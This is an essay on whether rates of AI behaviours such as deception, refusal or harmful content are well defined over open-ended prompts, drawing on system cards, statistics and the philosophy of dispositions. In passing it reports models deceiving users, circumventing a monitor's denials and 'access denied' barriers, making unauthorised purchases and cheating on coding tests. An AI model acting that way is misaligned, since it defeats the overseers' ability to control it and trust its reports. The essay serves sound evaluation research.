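# Whether the rate of an AI behaviour over open-ended prompts is well defined

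## What a behaviour rate is and what it depends on

A behaviour rate is the share of prompts on which an AI model does a particular thing, such as deceiving a user, refusing a request or giving dangerous instructions. Companies that build language models publish such rates when they release a model, and so do outside testers, typically in a sentence like "the model deceives in 3% of cases". A prompt is everything the model receives before it responds, including the user's request, any standing instructions from the developer, the earlier turns of the conversation and the results of any tools the model has used. Nobody has a complete list of possible prompts, and anyone can write a new one, so it is unclear from the sentence alone which prompts the 3% refers to.

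OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, reports that the "Thinking" version of the model was deceptive 1.6% of the time on real user traffic. It also gives five other deception rates for the same model, on other sets of prompts, alongside those of its predecessor.

| Prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
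| Prompts resembling traffic that had earlier led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions that need a web search, with a broken search tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks that cannot be completed | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 looks far more honest than GPT-5.1 on real traffic but less honest on impossible coding tasks. Part of the spread in these rates comes from how OpenAI measured them. For real traffic, an automated monitor checked the model's written reasoning for faults such as lies about tools and invented citations, whereas for the missing images OpenAI measured whether the model attempted an answer. The two image rows allow a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in how strictly the prompt specified the answer's format (for example,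 only an integer). That difference raised GPT-5.2's rate from 54% to 88.8% but left GPT-5.1's unchanged.

### Definitions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on the next. The per-prompt probability p(x) is the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it receives prompt x. The direct way to estimate it is to sample many responses to the prompt and count how many show the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability and found that it is below 1% but above zero for many prompts, including some that the model refuses on most runs. A single harmless response is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe, since a prompt with a p(x) of 1% will look safe on about 99 runs out of 100.

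A prompt distribution D is a rule that gives each possible prompt, or set of prompts, a probability of being drawn. The behaviour rate is the average of p(x) when prompts come from D:

r(D) = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

r(D) is the chance of seeing the behaviour if one draws a prompt from D and runs the model on it once. The formula is simpler when a tester switches off the model's randomness, as ARC, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, did in experiments from 2024. Each p(x) is then either 0 or 1, and the rate is the probability that D gives to the prompts that trigger the behaviour. ARC allows D to be any formally specified distribution, and its eight test distributions included strings of hexadecimal code and scrambled English words. The rates on these distributions are well defined, and ARC could check them by brute-force sampling, although hardly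 any user would send such a prompt.

### What has to be fixed

r(D) is a number only once an evaluator has settled the model and its settings, the behaviour and the judge who recognises it, the distribution D, and the unit to count. This list largely follows *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which examines attack success rates, the share of attempts to extract a harmful response that a judge counts as successful.

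The settings include the degree of randomness (the "temperature"), the maximum length of a response and the amount of reasoning the model does before answering. An average can hide their effects. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature on 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the probabilities for individual prompts became much more varied. Chouldechova and colleagues also class the developer's standing instructions as a setting, whereas the definition above puts them in the prompt. Either convention works if the evaluator states the instructions, which can affect the rate considerably. In the simulated office tasks of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. The figure fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added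 a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the criterion it is supposed to apply, because an automated judge can misapply the criterion, and even a precise criterion can be useless. Their example of a useless criterion defines an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". When the criterion is a matter of degree, the cut-off can affect the rate more than anything else does. OpenAI used a monitor to grade GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, built from OpenAI employees' past work, on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 19.46% of the tasks at severity 1 or 2, and 0.135% at severity 3 or above. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 3 therefore lowers the rate more than a hundredfold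 for the same model on the same tasks.

The unit is easy to overlook because the word "cases" doesn't specify it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 document gives both the percentage of claims that contain a factual error and the percentage of responses that contain at least one major factual error. These can differ widely. If each response makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of responses contain a mistake. Similarly, an external benchmark in the Astra document counts an attack scenario as a success for the attacker if any of up to 15 attempts works, which gives a higher rate than counting single attempts.

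### A worked example

Suppose the model, the judge and the unit are settled, and prompts come in only three types. The model misbehaves with probability 0.01% on everyday prompts, 2% on prompts that put it under pressure, say with a deadline or a threat, and 60% on contrived prompts built to provoke the behaviour. The overall rate then depends only on the proportion of each type among the prompts.

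| Everyday / pressure / contrived | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 99% / 0.9% / 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.8% |
| one third each | 21% |

The model is the same in every row, but the highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. An evaluator who was free to choose the mix could get any rate from 0.01% to 60%.

In the top row, contrived prompts make up one case in a thousand but contribute 0.06 of the 0.088 percentage points, about two thirds of the total. If they made up two in a thousand, a change that few samples would reveal, the rate would rise to about 0.15%. An evaluator who knows the everyday traffic very well can still get the rate badly wrong by misjudging how often contrived prompts occur.

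Comparisons between models also depend on the mix. Suppose a second model has probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 30% on the same three types. With the 99 / 0.9 / 0.1 mix, it misbehaves in 0.14% of cases, which is more often than the original model. With equal thirds, it misbehaves in about 10% of cases, about half as often as the original. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show the same kind of reversal.

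### Fixed lists and open-ended spaces

Much of this difficulty disappears when the prompts form a fixed list. If a benchmark has 500 questions and each counts equally, D gives each question a probability of 1/500 and every other prompt a probability of zero. Anyone with the list can recompute the rate, and the only uncertainty left comes from the randomness of the model's responses.

Readers, however, rarely care about those 500 questions themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on the statistics of AI testing. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The two need different calculations. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection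 from that wider set, and NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider set.

For a test of graduate-level physics, experts could roughly agree on what counts as a similar question. For deception or refusal, the test has to represent every situation in which somebody might use the model, and "similar" has no agreed meaning. The evaluator then has to decide on the estimand, which is the quantity the test is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial, where doctors use the survival of the participants to infer the survival of a wider population of patients. The analogy is helpful but makes the population in AI testing seem better defined than it is, since patients with a given disease exist whether or not anyone runs a trial, while many test prompts exist only because an evaluator wrote them.

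Averages over hand-built tests often leave this decision implicit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, averages the rate of covert actions over 24 test environments in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* and finds that GPT-5 acts deceptively about half as often as the earlier model o3. A plain average gives each environment a weight of 1/24. That weight depends on the number of environments in the test, not on how often similar situations arise in real use, so adding a 25th environment would change it.

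### Three questions in one phrase

To ask whether a behaviour rate is "well defined" is to ask at least three things, and they have different answers.

Once D is specified, the rate exists. Each p(x) lies between 0 and 1 and the probabilities in D add up to 1, so the average is a definite number between 0 and 1, even if there are infinitely many prompts. In practice, D has to be an actual rule, and "realistic prompts" is not one. Jones and colleagues gave a fixed written instruction to a particular model at a particular temperature and drew 100,000 prompts from the output. This procedure determines a distribution, even if one objects to the prompts it produces.

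It is harder to say whether any one D deserves to be called the distribution of cases. Giving every possible prompt the same probability is impossible if prompts can be any length. Real traffic is an obvious choice for predicting what users will encounter, but it comes from one product at one time and may contain very few of the prompts that a determined attacker would send. It seems that a D can be singled out only for a particular purpose, which differs between evaluators.

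The lack of a privileged D would hardly matter in practice if reasonable choices of D gave similar rates. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between behaviours, but the available figures are not encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two rates of disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed in 5.2% of conversations that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The forecast based on an approximately representative sample of past conversations was 0.07%, about seventy times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic, so the two rates should not be expected to match.

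Rates can also differ between two tests of the same general kind. The Astra document describes two evaluations of whether a model respects a barrier in a professional setting, either of which could reasonably be titled "circumvents restrictions". OpenAI built both specially and ran them at maximum reasoning effort. When a monitoring system had denied a request and told the model to avoid similar actions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs. When the barrier was part of the environment, such as an "access denied" error, the model tried to get round it in 64% of runs.

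### What the rates are for

Evaluators use behaviour rates to compare models, to decide on releases and to forecast harm, and the choice of D affects each use differently.

Comparing models requires only that their order be stable across choices of D. If one model has a lower p(x) than another on every prompt, it has a lower rate under every D. If each is better on some prompts, their order can depend on D, so a claim that one model is "more honest" must specify D. The tests must also estimate the same quantity for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of published attack success rates often don't meet this condition, and liken the error to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

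The size of the rate also matters for a release decision. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than its predecessor, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and judged that 0.07% was low enough to meet its safety bar. That reasoning only works if D resembles actual use. The 5.2% from the difficult conversations can't be judged against the same bar, because it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

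The choice of prompt distribution, D, matters most in forecasting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe that ordinary safety tests often draw on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", with prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. They regard such tests as crucial for seeing how a model behaves under stress, but as weak evidence of how often it will misbehave after release. Even a low rate can produce many failures when a model is widely used. At the worked example's rate of about 0.09%, a million prompts would produce about 880 failures, yet a test of 1,000 prompts from exactly the right distribution would have a four in ten chance of producing none. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a July 2026 news article, makes a similar point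 about the longest bar in an OpenAI chart of misaligned behaviour. Its value is only 0.00251, but that is a proportion of real coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff.

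## Whether a neutral distribution over all prompts exists

An evaluator cannot avoid choosing D by giving every possible prompt the same probability, because standard probability theory rules out such a distribution. Each workaround requires the evaluator to choose something else, whether a maximum length, an order, a description, a programming language or a model.

### Why prompts cannot all have the same probability

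A prompt is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. There are infinitely many such strings, but one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, for example by listing shorter strings first and sorting those of equal length alphabetically. Standard probability theory requires countable additivity, which means that if no two events in a numbered list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even when the list never ends.

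Suppose every prompt has the same probability q. If q is above zero, any collection of more than 1/q prompts has a total probability above 1. If q is zero, the probabilities of all prompts add up to zero. The total has to be exactly 1, so no distribution gives every prompt the same probability.

A uniform distribution can exist over some infinite sets, such as the points on a line segment. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* that this depends on whether the set's members can be numbered. A segment has too many points to number, so half of it can have probability 1/2 even though each point has probability zero. Prompts can be numbered, so if each prompt had probability zero, every set of prompts would too.

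The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed giving up countable additivity, so that probabilities need to add up only over finite collections. Each prompt can then have probability 0 while all prompts together have probability 1. The philosophers Wenmackers and Horsten find this odd. In *Fair Infinite Lotteries* (2010), they instead give each outcome an infinitesimal probability, which is a positive number smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

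Both proposals are consistent, but neither helps an evaluator who needs prompts to test. Any procedure that reliably outputs a prompt has some ordinary probability of producing each one, and those probabilities add up to 1, so the procedure favours some prompts over others. Giving up countable additivity also creates a problem for statistics. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) points out that scientists routinely use laws of large numbers that rely on it.

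### Equal weight up to a maximum length

Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so a given model can receive only finitely many prompts, and a uniform distribution over them does exist. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V times as many prompts of length L as of length L − 1, so prompts of the maximum length make up about 1 − 1/V of the total. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 99.999%.

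Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish. Even if 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens made sense at any given point in a text, a random string of 100 tokens would have a 1 in 10^200 chance of making sense throughout. An evaluator would therefore never draw a readable prompt. The rate is as well defined as the ones ARC measured on random hexadecimal code, but it only describes how the model reacts to noise.

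The choice of maximum length also has a large effect. If a developer raises it from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the prompts that previously had all the probability now have a combined probability of about 1 in 10^5000. Models also have different vocabularies, so a distribution that is uniform over one model's tokens is generally not uniform over another's.

### Limiting frequencies

Instead of fixing a maximum, one could list all prompts, find the share of the first n that trigger the behaviour, and see what value this share approaches as n grows. Number theorists use this idea, called natural or asymptotic density, to say that half of all whole numbers are even.

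The answer depends on the order of the list. Suppose the model's randomness is off, so each prompt either triggers the behaviour or doesn't. Suppose also that there are infinitely many prompts of each kind. Call the triggering prompts t1, t2, t3 and so on, and the harmless ones h1, h2, h3 and so on. Each list below contains every prompt exactly once.

| Order of the list | Limiting share of triggering prompts |
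|---|---|
| t1, h1, t2, h2, t3, h3, … | 1/2 |
| t1, h1, h2, h3, t2, h4, h5, h6, … | 1/4 |
| t1, t2, t3, h1, t4, t5, t6, h2, … | 3/4 |
| Triggering prompts only at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000, … | 0 |
| Harmless prompts only at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000, … | 1 |

The share of triggering prompts approaches any other target between 0 and 1 if each step adds the next triggering prompt when the share so far is below the target, and the next harmless one otherwise.

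If prompts are listed from shortest to longest, the longest ones make up most of the list at every stage, so it is again mostly gibberish. The share of prompts on which a model misbehaves may also fail to converge. If it misbehaves exactly when a prompt has an even number of tokens, the share is about 99.999% each time the list completes an even length and about 0.001% each time it completes an odd one. Kerkvliet and Meester developed a broader notion of uniformity that settles some such cases and would give 1/2 here. But their method starts from the order of the numbers, and prompts have no inherent order.

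A probability that ignores the order of the prompts would cover almost nothing of interest, as Pruss (2022) shows in a short proof. Renumbering can turn any infinite set of prompts that leaves out infinitely many others into any other set of that kind, so all such sets must have the same probability. The even-numbered prompts are one such set, and they divide into two more, the multiples of four and the remaining even numbers. The shared probability must therefore equal twice itself, which makes it zero. The even-numbered and odd-numbered prompts would then each have probability zero, but together they include every prompt and should have probability 1. An order-free probability can therefore apply only to finite sets and to sets that leave out finitely many prompts. Under such a probability, a behaviour that occurs on infinitely many prompts and fails to occur on infinitely many others would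 have no rate.

Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Wenmackers and Horsten give up neutrality between numberings, with some discomfort. Norton and Parker (2021), in *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, keep neutrality but disagree about the consequences. Norton accepts that drawing a multiple of four is as likely as drawing an even number, and abandons the usual rule for adding chances. Parker keeps only comparisons, so that a set is less likely than any larger set that contains it, but many pairs of sets cannot be compared. On Parker's view, one could say that a model misbehaves less than another if it misbehaves on only some of the prompts that trigger the other. This ranking is sensible but leaves many pairs of models unranked and never produces a percentage.

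### Equal weight for descriptions

Evaluators usually think about topics, users and situations rather than strings, and could give equal weight to those instead. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to prefer one of them. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand used a geometry problem to show how the principle can go wrong. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

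- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random. The chord is longer for a third of the possible angles, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a radius and then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is in the inner half, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

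Each method treats its own alternatives equally, and nothing in the question favours one method.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that the question does have a single answer. The question doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so the answer should not depend on them. Drory's *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) sets out the steps. Let r be the distance from the circle's centre to the chord's midpoint. If orientation doesn't matter, the probability density of the midpoint depends only on r. If size doesn't matter, the density is proportional to r^(q − 2) for some constant q, and the chance of a longer chord is (1/2)^q. Jaynes's requirement about position then forces q to be 1, which gives 1/2. According to a letter on Cut-the-Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox* page, Charles Tyler threw straws at a circle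 until 128 had hit it, and the results matched Jaynes's answer.

Drory objects that throwing straws was already a choice of method. Jaynes pictured a straw that lies still while the circle moves beneath it, which changes the chord's midpoint. If the experimenter instead throws a dart to fix the midpoint and then draws the chord around it, the same three symmetries give 1/4. If a spinning needle picks a point on the edge and then a direction, they give 1/3. Drory tested a version of the needle method by balancing a stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side, a share of 0.339. The symmetries help work out what a given method implies, but they don't determine which method to use.

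Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, goes further and argues that the set of chords has no natural measure, so one could probably find a measure that gives any answer between 0 and 1. Jaynes made a fairly modest claim for the symmetry argument. In a passage quoted in the Cut-the-Knot letter, he wrote that the new viewpoint was perhaps no more correct in principle, but would be "more useful in practice".

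The same problem arises with prompts. Suppose a test of harmful requests covers drugs, fraud and weapons, which the evaluator splits into two, two and six subtopics respectively. If the model complies with every request about weapons and no others, its compliance rate is 33% when the topics have equal weight and 60% when the subtopics do. This difficulty is closely related to what philosophers call the reference class problem. Jaynes's solution looks even less promising for prompts than for chords, because prompts have few obvious symmetries. Translating a request from English into Finnish preserves its meaning, but nobody would expect the two versions to be equally common.

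### Weighting by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter met a similar problem when they tried to define machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to average an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, and noted that a uniform distribution over infinitely many environments was not available. Their solution was to give simpler environments more weight. The score of an agent π is

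Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight.

The same construction works for prompts if each prompt x gets a weight of 2^(−K(x)), the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and p(x) replaces the reward. The result is a proper behaviour rate that needs no maximum prompt length and includes every prompt.

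No program can compute K exactly, so an evaluator would have to approximate it. Simple cases would also dominate the distribution. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the Legg-Hutter score, although nearly all environments are more complex. In a plain text file, 100 bits hold about 12 characters. A distribution of this kind would give very little weight to a long, detailed request.

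A deeper difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor issue because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so K changes by at most a constant, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

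Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of weights. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Under some other permitted weights, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to 0 while some other agents score arbitrarily close to 1. The proof gives nearly all the weight to one environment, where the first action decides whether the agent receives full reward or none forever, and AIXI takes the action that leads to none. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable strategy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the highest score under some choice of weights. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

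A similar trick works for prompts. For any reference machine, we can build a second one on which the one-bit program "1" prints any chosen prompt, while every program for the old machine needs ten zeros in front of it. The second machine can compute everything the first can. After rescaling, however, the chosen prompt has at least 99.8% of the weight, so the behaviour rate is almost exactly the p(x) of that prompt.

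Probably nobody would use such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily the machines simulate each other, and found that none exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help much, because someone has to choose the standard. Ordinary programming languages would presumably give more similar rates than machines designed to give different ones, but a translator between two languages usually takes thousands of bits, which is far too long for the theory to guarantee similar rates.

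### Language models as a source of natural prompts

Language models seem to provide a more practical distribution. A model assigns a probability to every piece of text, with very little going to gibberish, and an evaluator can sample prompts from it directly, as Jones and colleagues did. The evaluator still has to choose which model to use and what instructions to give it.

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, most of it by people, and then train it to follow instructions. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven models before and after the second stage by asking them to continue human conversations. Before the second stage, human replies were about as predictable to the models as their own. Afterwards, their own replies were very predictable to them and human replies much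 less so. Kang and colleagues conclude that the earlier versions imitate users better, which seems right. But such a model approximates the text it learned from, so "natural" then means typical of one company's training data, much of which looks nothing like a request to an assistant.

Models also differ from each other. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real users with 24 models that played the user in conversations about coding and writing, with goals taken from 5,000 real conversations for each task. Its measure of the gap is zero when the two distributions of behaviour match. For coding, the gap ranged from 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.608 for a small Qwen model, while two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028. Most of the simulators resembled each other, so agreement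 between several models is weak evidence that they match the natural distribution.

The instructions given to a model also affect the prompts it writes. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries submitted to a Danish search system with three sets generated by OpenAI models. The real queries averaged 7.0 words, while the generated sets averaged 21.5, 14.4 and 6.5, depending on the model and the requested style. The set averaging 6.5 words still had far fewer one-word queries, at 0.2% compared with 8.8% of the real queries. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Kim and Radicchi question whether a language model has any single fixed distribution that repeated questions could reveal.

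These differences affect measured rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents in customer-service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users made the agents' job easier because they volunteered all the relevant information at the start and never became properly frustrated. These are success rates, but a test for misbehaviour that appears under pressure could have the same bias.

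### What an evaluator can still rely on

None of these failures affects a rate under a stated prompt distribution D, and theorists often work this way. The main theorem on error rates in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), for example, applies to whichever prompt distribution the reader supplies.

An infinite space of prompts also doesn't make such a rate hard to estimate. Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently from D and runs the model once on each. Each run shows the behaviour with probability r, so the observed share has a mean of r and a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n). This is at most 1/(2√n), or 5 percentage points for 100 prompts and half a point for 10,000. It doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

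The evaluator can't get a rate that holds regardless of D. As in the previous section's worked example, changing the mix of prompts can move the rate to any value between the lowest and highest p(x).

In practice, two reasonable distributions will have something in common, and one can calculate how far apart their rates can be. Call them D and D′, and let δ be the share of probability that one would have to move between prompts to turn D into D′. Statisticians call δ the total variation distance. The largest change occurs when all of this probability moves from prompts with the lowest p(x) to prompts with the highest, so

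|r(D′) − r(D)| ≤ δ · (p_max − p_min).

If δ is 5% and p(x) ranges from 0 to 60%, the rate changes by at most 3 percentage points. This bound is informative for a behaviour with a rate of 30%, but nearly useless for one with a rate of 0.09%, because it only limits the new rate to 3.09%. A rare behaviour often has a high p_max and is rare only because few prompts trigger it, so a small shift towards those prompts can multiply the rate.

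The worked example shows that the rate can change by as much as the bound allows. Doubling the share of contrived prompts there, in place of everyday ones, gives a δ of only 0.1% but raises the rate by about two thirds. To guarantee that the rate stays within a tenth of its original value, δ would have to be below 0.015%, or about one prompt in 7,000.

A second bound suits rare behaviours better because it limits the ratio of the two rates. Suppose that no prompt is more than c times as likely under one distribution as under the other. Each term D(x) · p(x) in the sum then changes by at most a factor of c, so the sum does too:

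r(D)/c ≤ r(D′) ≤ c · r(D).

With c = 2, a rate of 0.09% can fall no lower than 0.045% and rise no higher than 0.18%, however large p_max is.

The condition is hard to meet, though. No finite c works if some prompt has positive probability under D′ but zero under D, which is always the case when D is a fixed benchmark and D′ is real use. Even without such prompts, c can be very large when prompts are long. If one language model gives every token of a 1,000-token prompt a probability just 1% higher than another model does, the whole prompt is about 21,000 times as likely under the first. The bound is most useful when D and D′ contain the same types of prompt in different proportions and the prompts within each type have the same distribution, because c then depends only on how the proportions change.

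If most of D′ meets the condition but a share δ′ consists of prompts that are more than c times as likely as under D, or entirely new, the two ideas combine to give

r(D′) ≤ c · r(D) + δ′ · p_max.

For a rate of 0.09%, with c = 2, δ′ = 0.1% and p_max = 60%, the new rate is at most 0.24%. A quarter of that limit comes from one prompt in a thousand. An evaluator who can't estimate δ′ has no such guarantee, but can still report the range of rates over several plausible distributions.

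## Dispositions as proportions of possible cases

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility concerns what the glass would or could do. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. To say whether an object has a disposition, they must decide which possible situations count and in how many of them the object has to respond. An evaluator faces much the same problem, since a claim that a model is deceptive also covers prompts that nobody has sent.

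### The simple conditional analysis

On the traditional account of dispositions, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way exactly when it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if someone struck it. The philosopher David Lewis states this account in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), but he considers it false and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it.

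Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the wire is already live. Philosophers call such a device a fink. Barbara Vetter describes two related problems in *Multi-track dispositions* (2013). Packaging can "mask" a vase's fragility by keeping it from breaking when something hits it, and explosives attached to a concrete block can "mimic" fragility by shattering the block when something hits it. Like the packaging, software that blocks a model's harmful answers before users see them lowers the product's rate of harmful answers without changing what the model is disposed to write.

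Lewis's repair requires the object to keep the relevant internal property while it responds. Other philosophers restrict the analysis to normal conditions or add an "other things being equal" clause. Vetter argues that such repairs are not enough, because the stimulus comes in degrees. Suppose two vases, Ming and Meissen, both count as fragile. Ming breaks under any blow of at least 5 newtons, and the more delicate Meissen breaks under any blow of at least 1 newton. If fragility means breaking under any blow of at least 1 newton, Ming isn't fragile, because it survives a blow of 2 newtons. If the minimum is 5 newtons, both vases are fragile, but when Meissen breaks under a blow of 2 newtons, that doesn't count as a display of its fragility. "The model deceives users under pressure" has the same problem, since pressure comes in degrees and two models can start deceiving users at different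 levels of it.

### Manley and Wasserman's proposal

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that the analysis can't be saved by making the stimulus extremely precise, for example a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness. Their example is a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel". The block withstands almost anything, but if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the precise stimulus happened to describe exactly this drop, the block would count as fragile under the analysis, which it plainly isn't.

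The reverse case is a crystal glass that would break in every kind of fall except one. If the precise stimulus happens to be that one fall, the glass doesn't count as fragile, although it is. Manley and Wasserman also object that one thing can be more fragile than another, whereas a single conditional is either true or false.

Their own proposal combines many precise conditionals:

A thing N is disposed to M when C exactly if N would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

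A C-case is a specific way for the condition C to come about, such as a fall from a certain height at a certain angle. The glass is fragile and the block is not, because only the glass breaks in enough of these cases. The proportion need not be a majority. Manley and Wasserman describe an imaginary man who would become violent on about a third of evenings, and they count him as disposed to become violent in the evening.

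This account is very close to a behaviour rate with a threshold. If C is a type of prompt and D includes only prompts of that type, the proportion of C-cases in which the model shows the behaviour is r(D), and the model has the disposition if r(D) is high enough.

A model that fails on one odd prompt, such as a particular string of nonsense words, is then not disposed to misbehave, just as the block isn't fragile. That conclusion requires evidence that the failure is isolated, which finding one such prompt doesn't provide. Even an isolated failure can be dangerous. Someone who knows about the weak corner can break the block every time, and an attacker who knows the string can send it as often as they like. The crystal glass corresponds to a model that behaves badly on nearly every prompt of some type but passes the one the evaluator tried.

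Defenders of conditional analyses reply that counterexamples refute particular analyses and not the whole approach, just as Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to "knowledge is justified true belief" didn't show that every list of conditions for knowledge must fail. They add that the objection depends on centring, an optional assumption that the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is. Suppose someone drops the block on its weak corner. With centring, only that drop matters, so "it would break if dropped" is true and the analysis makes the block fragile. Without centring, the conditional could also cover other drops and come out false. These defenders also think that a small variation on the block causes trouble for the proportion account. Their reply may well show that conditional analyses can work, but it doesn't help an evaluator much, because a conditional that covers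 many drops still needs a rule for which drops to include.

### Cases that involve chance

The block and the glass behave predictably once the details of the fall are fixed, but language models often behave unpredictably even when the prompt is fixed. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. The object is clearly fragile, but no kind of fall would definitely break it, so on a strict reading of Manley and Wasserman's proposal it breaks in none of the cases.

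As one remedy, Manley and Wasserman consider counting the cases in which the object would probably break. Vetter prefers more specific cases, each a complete possible history centred on one object at one time. Each history already includes the outcome of any chance event, and the object breaks in 99% of them.

For prompts, the first remedy gives the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some cut-off, while Vetter's gives the average of p(x), which is the behaviour rate. The two can rank models differently. Suppose model A misbehaves with probability 40% on every prompt, and model B with probability 60% on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. The average is 40% for A and 6% for B, but if "probably" means more than 50%, the share of prompts above the cut-off is 0% for A and 10% for B. Manley and Wasserman acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that a very high chance of breaking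 should count more towards fragility than a moderately high one. Vetter's version avoids the second threshold and seems better for estimating how often something will happen.

### What makes a proportion suitable

Vetter's main objection concerns the word "suitable". If fragility is the disposition to break when dropped, a typical fragile glass might break in 70% of the relevant cases. But some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A loquacious person talks when happy, sad, alone or in company, so Manley and Wasserman count every situation that person might be in. They suspect that fragility, too, is a disposition to break in any situation, not just when dropped. But a glass is standing safely in a cupboard in most situations, and Vetter estimates that it would break in less than 1% of all situations.

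Both figures can be true of the same glass. If drops make up 1% of all situations and the glass never breaks otherwise, the overall proportion is 1% × 70% = 0.7%. The earlier worked example with everyday, pressure and contrived prompts has the same structure.

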